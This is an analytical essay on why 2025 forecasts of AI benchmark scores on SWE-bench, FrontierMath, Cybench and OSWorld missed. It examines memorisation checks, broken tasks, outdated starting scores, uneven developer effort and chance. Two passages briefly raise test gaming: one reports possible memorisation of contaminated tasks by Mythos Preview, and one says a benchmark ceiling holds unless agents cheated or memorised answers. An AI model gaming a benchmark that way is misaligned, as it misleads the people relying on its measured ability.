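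Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview had passed SWE-bench tasks from memory. Another model compared each fix with the human one and estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised it. Anthropic then dropped every task on which any of the models it was comparing appeared to have memorised the fix. At its main threshold, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

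This is decent evidence, but Anthropic was checking its own model with an imperfect detector. The detector mainly checks for copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that had memorised the function name in a hidden test but wrote the rest of the code itself. Anthropic also saw a pattern consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder suspicious tasks.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, have also passed their apparent ceiling. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its tasks are broken, yet the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers who reviewed the tasks called 34.1% of the benchmark broken, and for 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault they cited most often was that the tests were too lenient. That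 leaves about a quarter of the tasks unfairly hard, so the ceiling would be about 75% if those tasks were impossible.

Faulty tasks may still have slowed the rise in agents' scores in 2025 without stopping it. If Opus 4.5 solved as many of the 82 faulty tasks as GPT-5.2 apparently did (31), it must have solved about 89% of the other 418 to score 80.9% overall. This estimate is rough because it applies one model's result to another. But it suggests that the survey's median of 88% may have been a good forecast for the fair tasks, and that the faulty ones may account for the whole error.

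When a forecast is close to a benchmark's supposed ceiling, a reader can check that ceiling by counting the tasks that at least one agent has solved. The true ceiling is at least that high, unless the agents cheated or had memorized the answers.

### The reaction to o3

Epoch AI thinks forecasters reacted slightly too strongly to o3's result on FrontierMath, the mathematics test. The median forecast rose from roughly 11% before the announcement to 51% afterwards, while the record score rose from 2% to 24%. An Epoch AI analyst made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting the score to end the year clearly above 50%.

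The reaction to o3 looks more reasonable when measured in log-odds. Respondents who answered before o3 expected the score to rise from 2% to 11%, an increase of 1.8. Those who answered afterwards expected slower growth, from 24% to 51%, an increase of 1.2. The score actually rose to 40.7%, an increase of 0.8.

Much of the remaining error may come from the starting score, which was OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI measured 18.7% for o3, and a rise of 1.2 from there gives 43%, close to the actual 40.7%. This comparison is rough too, because OpenAI and Epoch AI may not have tested o3 with the same settings. Still, respondents could have judged the pace of progress fairly well and missed because they had the wrong starting score.

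The crowd's forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified but too low on Cybench and OSWorld, so the same reaction could be too strong for one agent benchmark and too weak for another.

One way to test for overreaction is to compare forecasts from just before and just after a release. If the forecast rises by more than the record score does, in log-odds, the forecaster must think the release also changed the pace of future progress, and should have a reason for thinking so. The FrontierMath respondents did not overreact by this test, since their median forecast rose by about 2.2 and the record by 2.7.

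### Old starting scores and changed tasks

For several weeks, the survey listed 55% as the best SWE-bench Verified score, although Pimpale and colleagues cite a public agent that had reached 62.2%. A starting score that is too low should make forecasts too low. This probably contributed to the low Cybench forecasts, where the organisers had overlooked a higher score, but it can't explain the SWE-bench error, because those forecasts were too high. A forecaster who predicted 88% from a starting score of 55% would have predicted 91% from 62.2%, assuming the same growth in log-odds, and would have missed by more.

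The effect is clearer in the survey's question about AI companies' revenue, because more respondents described their method. The organisers gave a total of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the result of $30.4 billion than the median forecast of $16 billion but still far too low, so the old figure explains only a small part of the error. An outdated starting figure is the easiest error to catch in a new forecast, since it only takes a search for a more recent score from the same tester.

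Changes to the tasks are harder to allow for. Nobody knows how much the 2025 revision of OSWorld changed the best score, but Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, suggest how large such effects can be. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 68.3% to 75.3%, when the test included the maintainers' latest fixes and the models had about four times as long to work. Anthropic didn't separate the effect of the fixes from that of the extra time.

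More repairs to OSWorld are likely, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of its tasks. Some errors make tasks too easy and others make them too hard, so forecasters can't assume that repairs will raise scores. They should at least state what happens to the forecast if the tasks change.

### Uneven effort by developers

Companies work much harder on some benchmarks than on others, which could explain why forecasts for the same year missed in opposite directions. Extending past scores would then produce forecasts that are too high for popular benchmarks, where developers have already made the easy gains, and too low for neglected ones, where models may score much higher once someone tests them properly.

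An agent's score depends on the effort put into its scaffold as well as on the model. With a simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a public agent using the same model scored 62.2%. On Cybench, they forecast a gap of only 11 points between simple agents and the best ones, which they thought was probably because far fewer people had tried to get high scores on that benchmark. Their forecast for the best agents was too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench. Effort also matters when comparing models. Brand and Denain got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from DeepSeek's R1-0528, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

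RE-Bench matches this explanation less well. The fitted trend was much too low, as expected for a neglected benchmark, but the survey's median was almost exactly right. The explanation is also easier to apply in hindsight. Respondents cited the heavy optimisation of SWE-bench as a reason to forecast high scores, and in early 2025 it would have been hard to tell whether further effort would keep raising them.

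A forecaster can judge how much effort a benchmark has already received by counting the companies that publish scores on it and by comparing one model's scores with a simple scaffold and with the best available one. If the scaffold makes a big difference, past growth may be a poor guide to future scores.

### Is chance enough?

Epoch AI also considered whether chance, here mostly the timing of model releases, explained the SWE-bench miss. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 six weeks later, the best Cybench score at the deadline might have been Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60%, and the survey's median would have been 2 points too high instead of 20 too low. If Mythos Preview had come out in December instead of April, the SWE-bench median would have been 6 points too low instead of 7 too high.

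The longer trend on SWE-bench Verified supports this view. The record rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 93.9% in April 2026. If log-odds had risen steadily between those dates, the score would have been about 90% at the end of 2025. The survey's forecast of 88% was close to that trend, and the record was temporarily below it. This comparison makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it should, because the April 2026 endpoint comes just after a big jump.

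The errors on different benchmarks are also related, since they depend on the same models. A simple way to describe this is to split the error on benchmark $j$, in log-odds, into two parts:

$$e_j = u + v_j$$

Here $u$ is how much better or worse the year's models were than expected overall, and $v_j$ is whatever was particular to that benchmark. If the two parts are independent, the average error over $n$ benchmarks has a variance of

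$$\sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{n}$$

Averaging over more benchmarks shrinks the error specific to each benchmark but not the error they share. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.56 over four benchmarks and 0.50 over a hundred. The survey's average error on the four agent benchmarks was +0.28, half the standard deviation of 0.56, so it is poor evidence that respondents generally expected too little progress.

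A shared shock can't explain why the forecasts missed in opposite directions. Opus 4.5 set the record on both Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, and SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. Only the $v_j$ can produce that difference. With the assumed standard deviation of 0.5, the highest and lowest of four errors would be at least this far apart about one time in nine, which is only somewhat unusual. Chance could explain the gap, so attributing a miss to a specific cause requires direct evidence for that cause rather than the size of the miss.

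It also matters little that the AI 2027 scenario, the fitted trend, the Harvard students and the survey respondents all forecast SWE-bench scores that were too high. All four forecasts were based on much the same scores, available in late 2024 and early 2025, and depended on what a few companies released over the following months. If no company happened to release a much stronger coding model in that time, all four would be too high for the same reason.

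Many of the forecasts made for 2026 already look too low, including Cotra's on software engineering and the expert panel's on time horizon. Like the earlier forecasts, these all depend on a single year's model releases, so they are closer to a second observation than to a dozen new ones. Showing that forecasters are systematically too cautious would take several more years of errors in the same direction.
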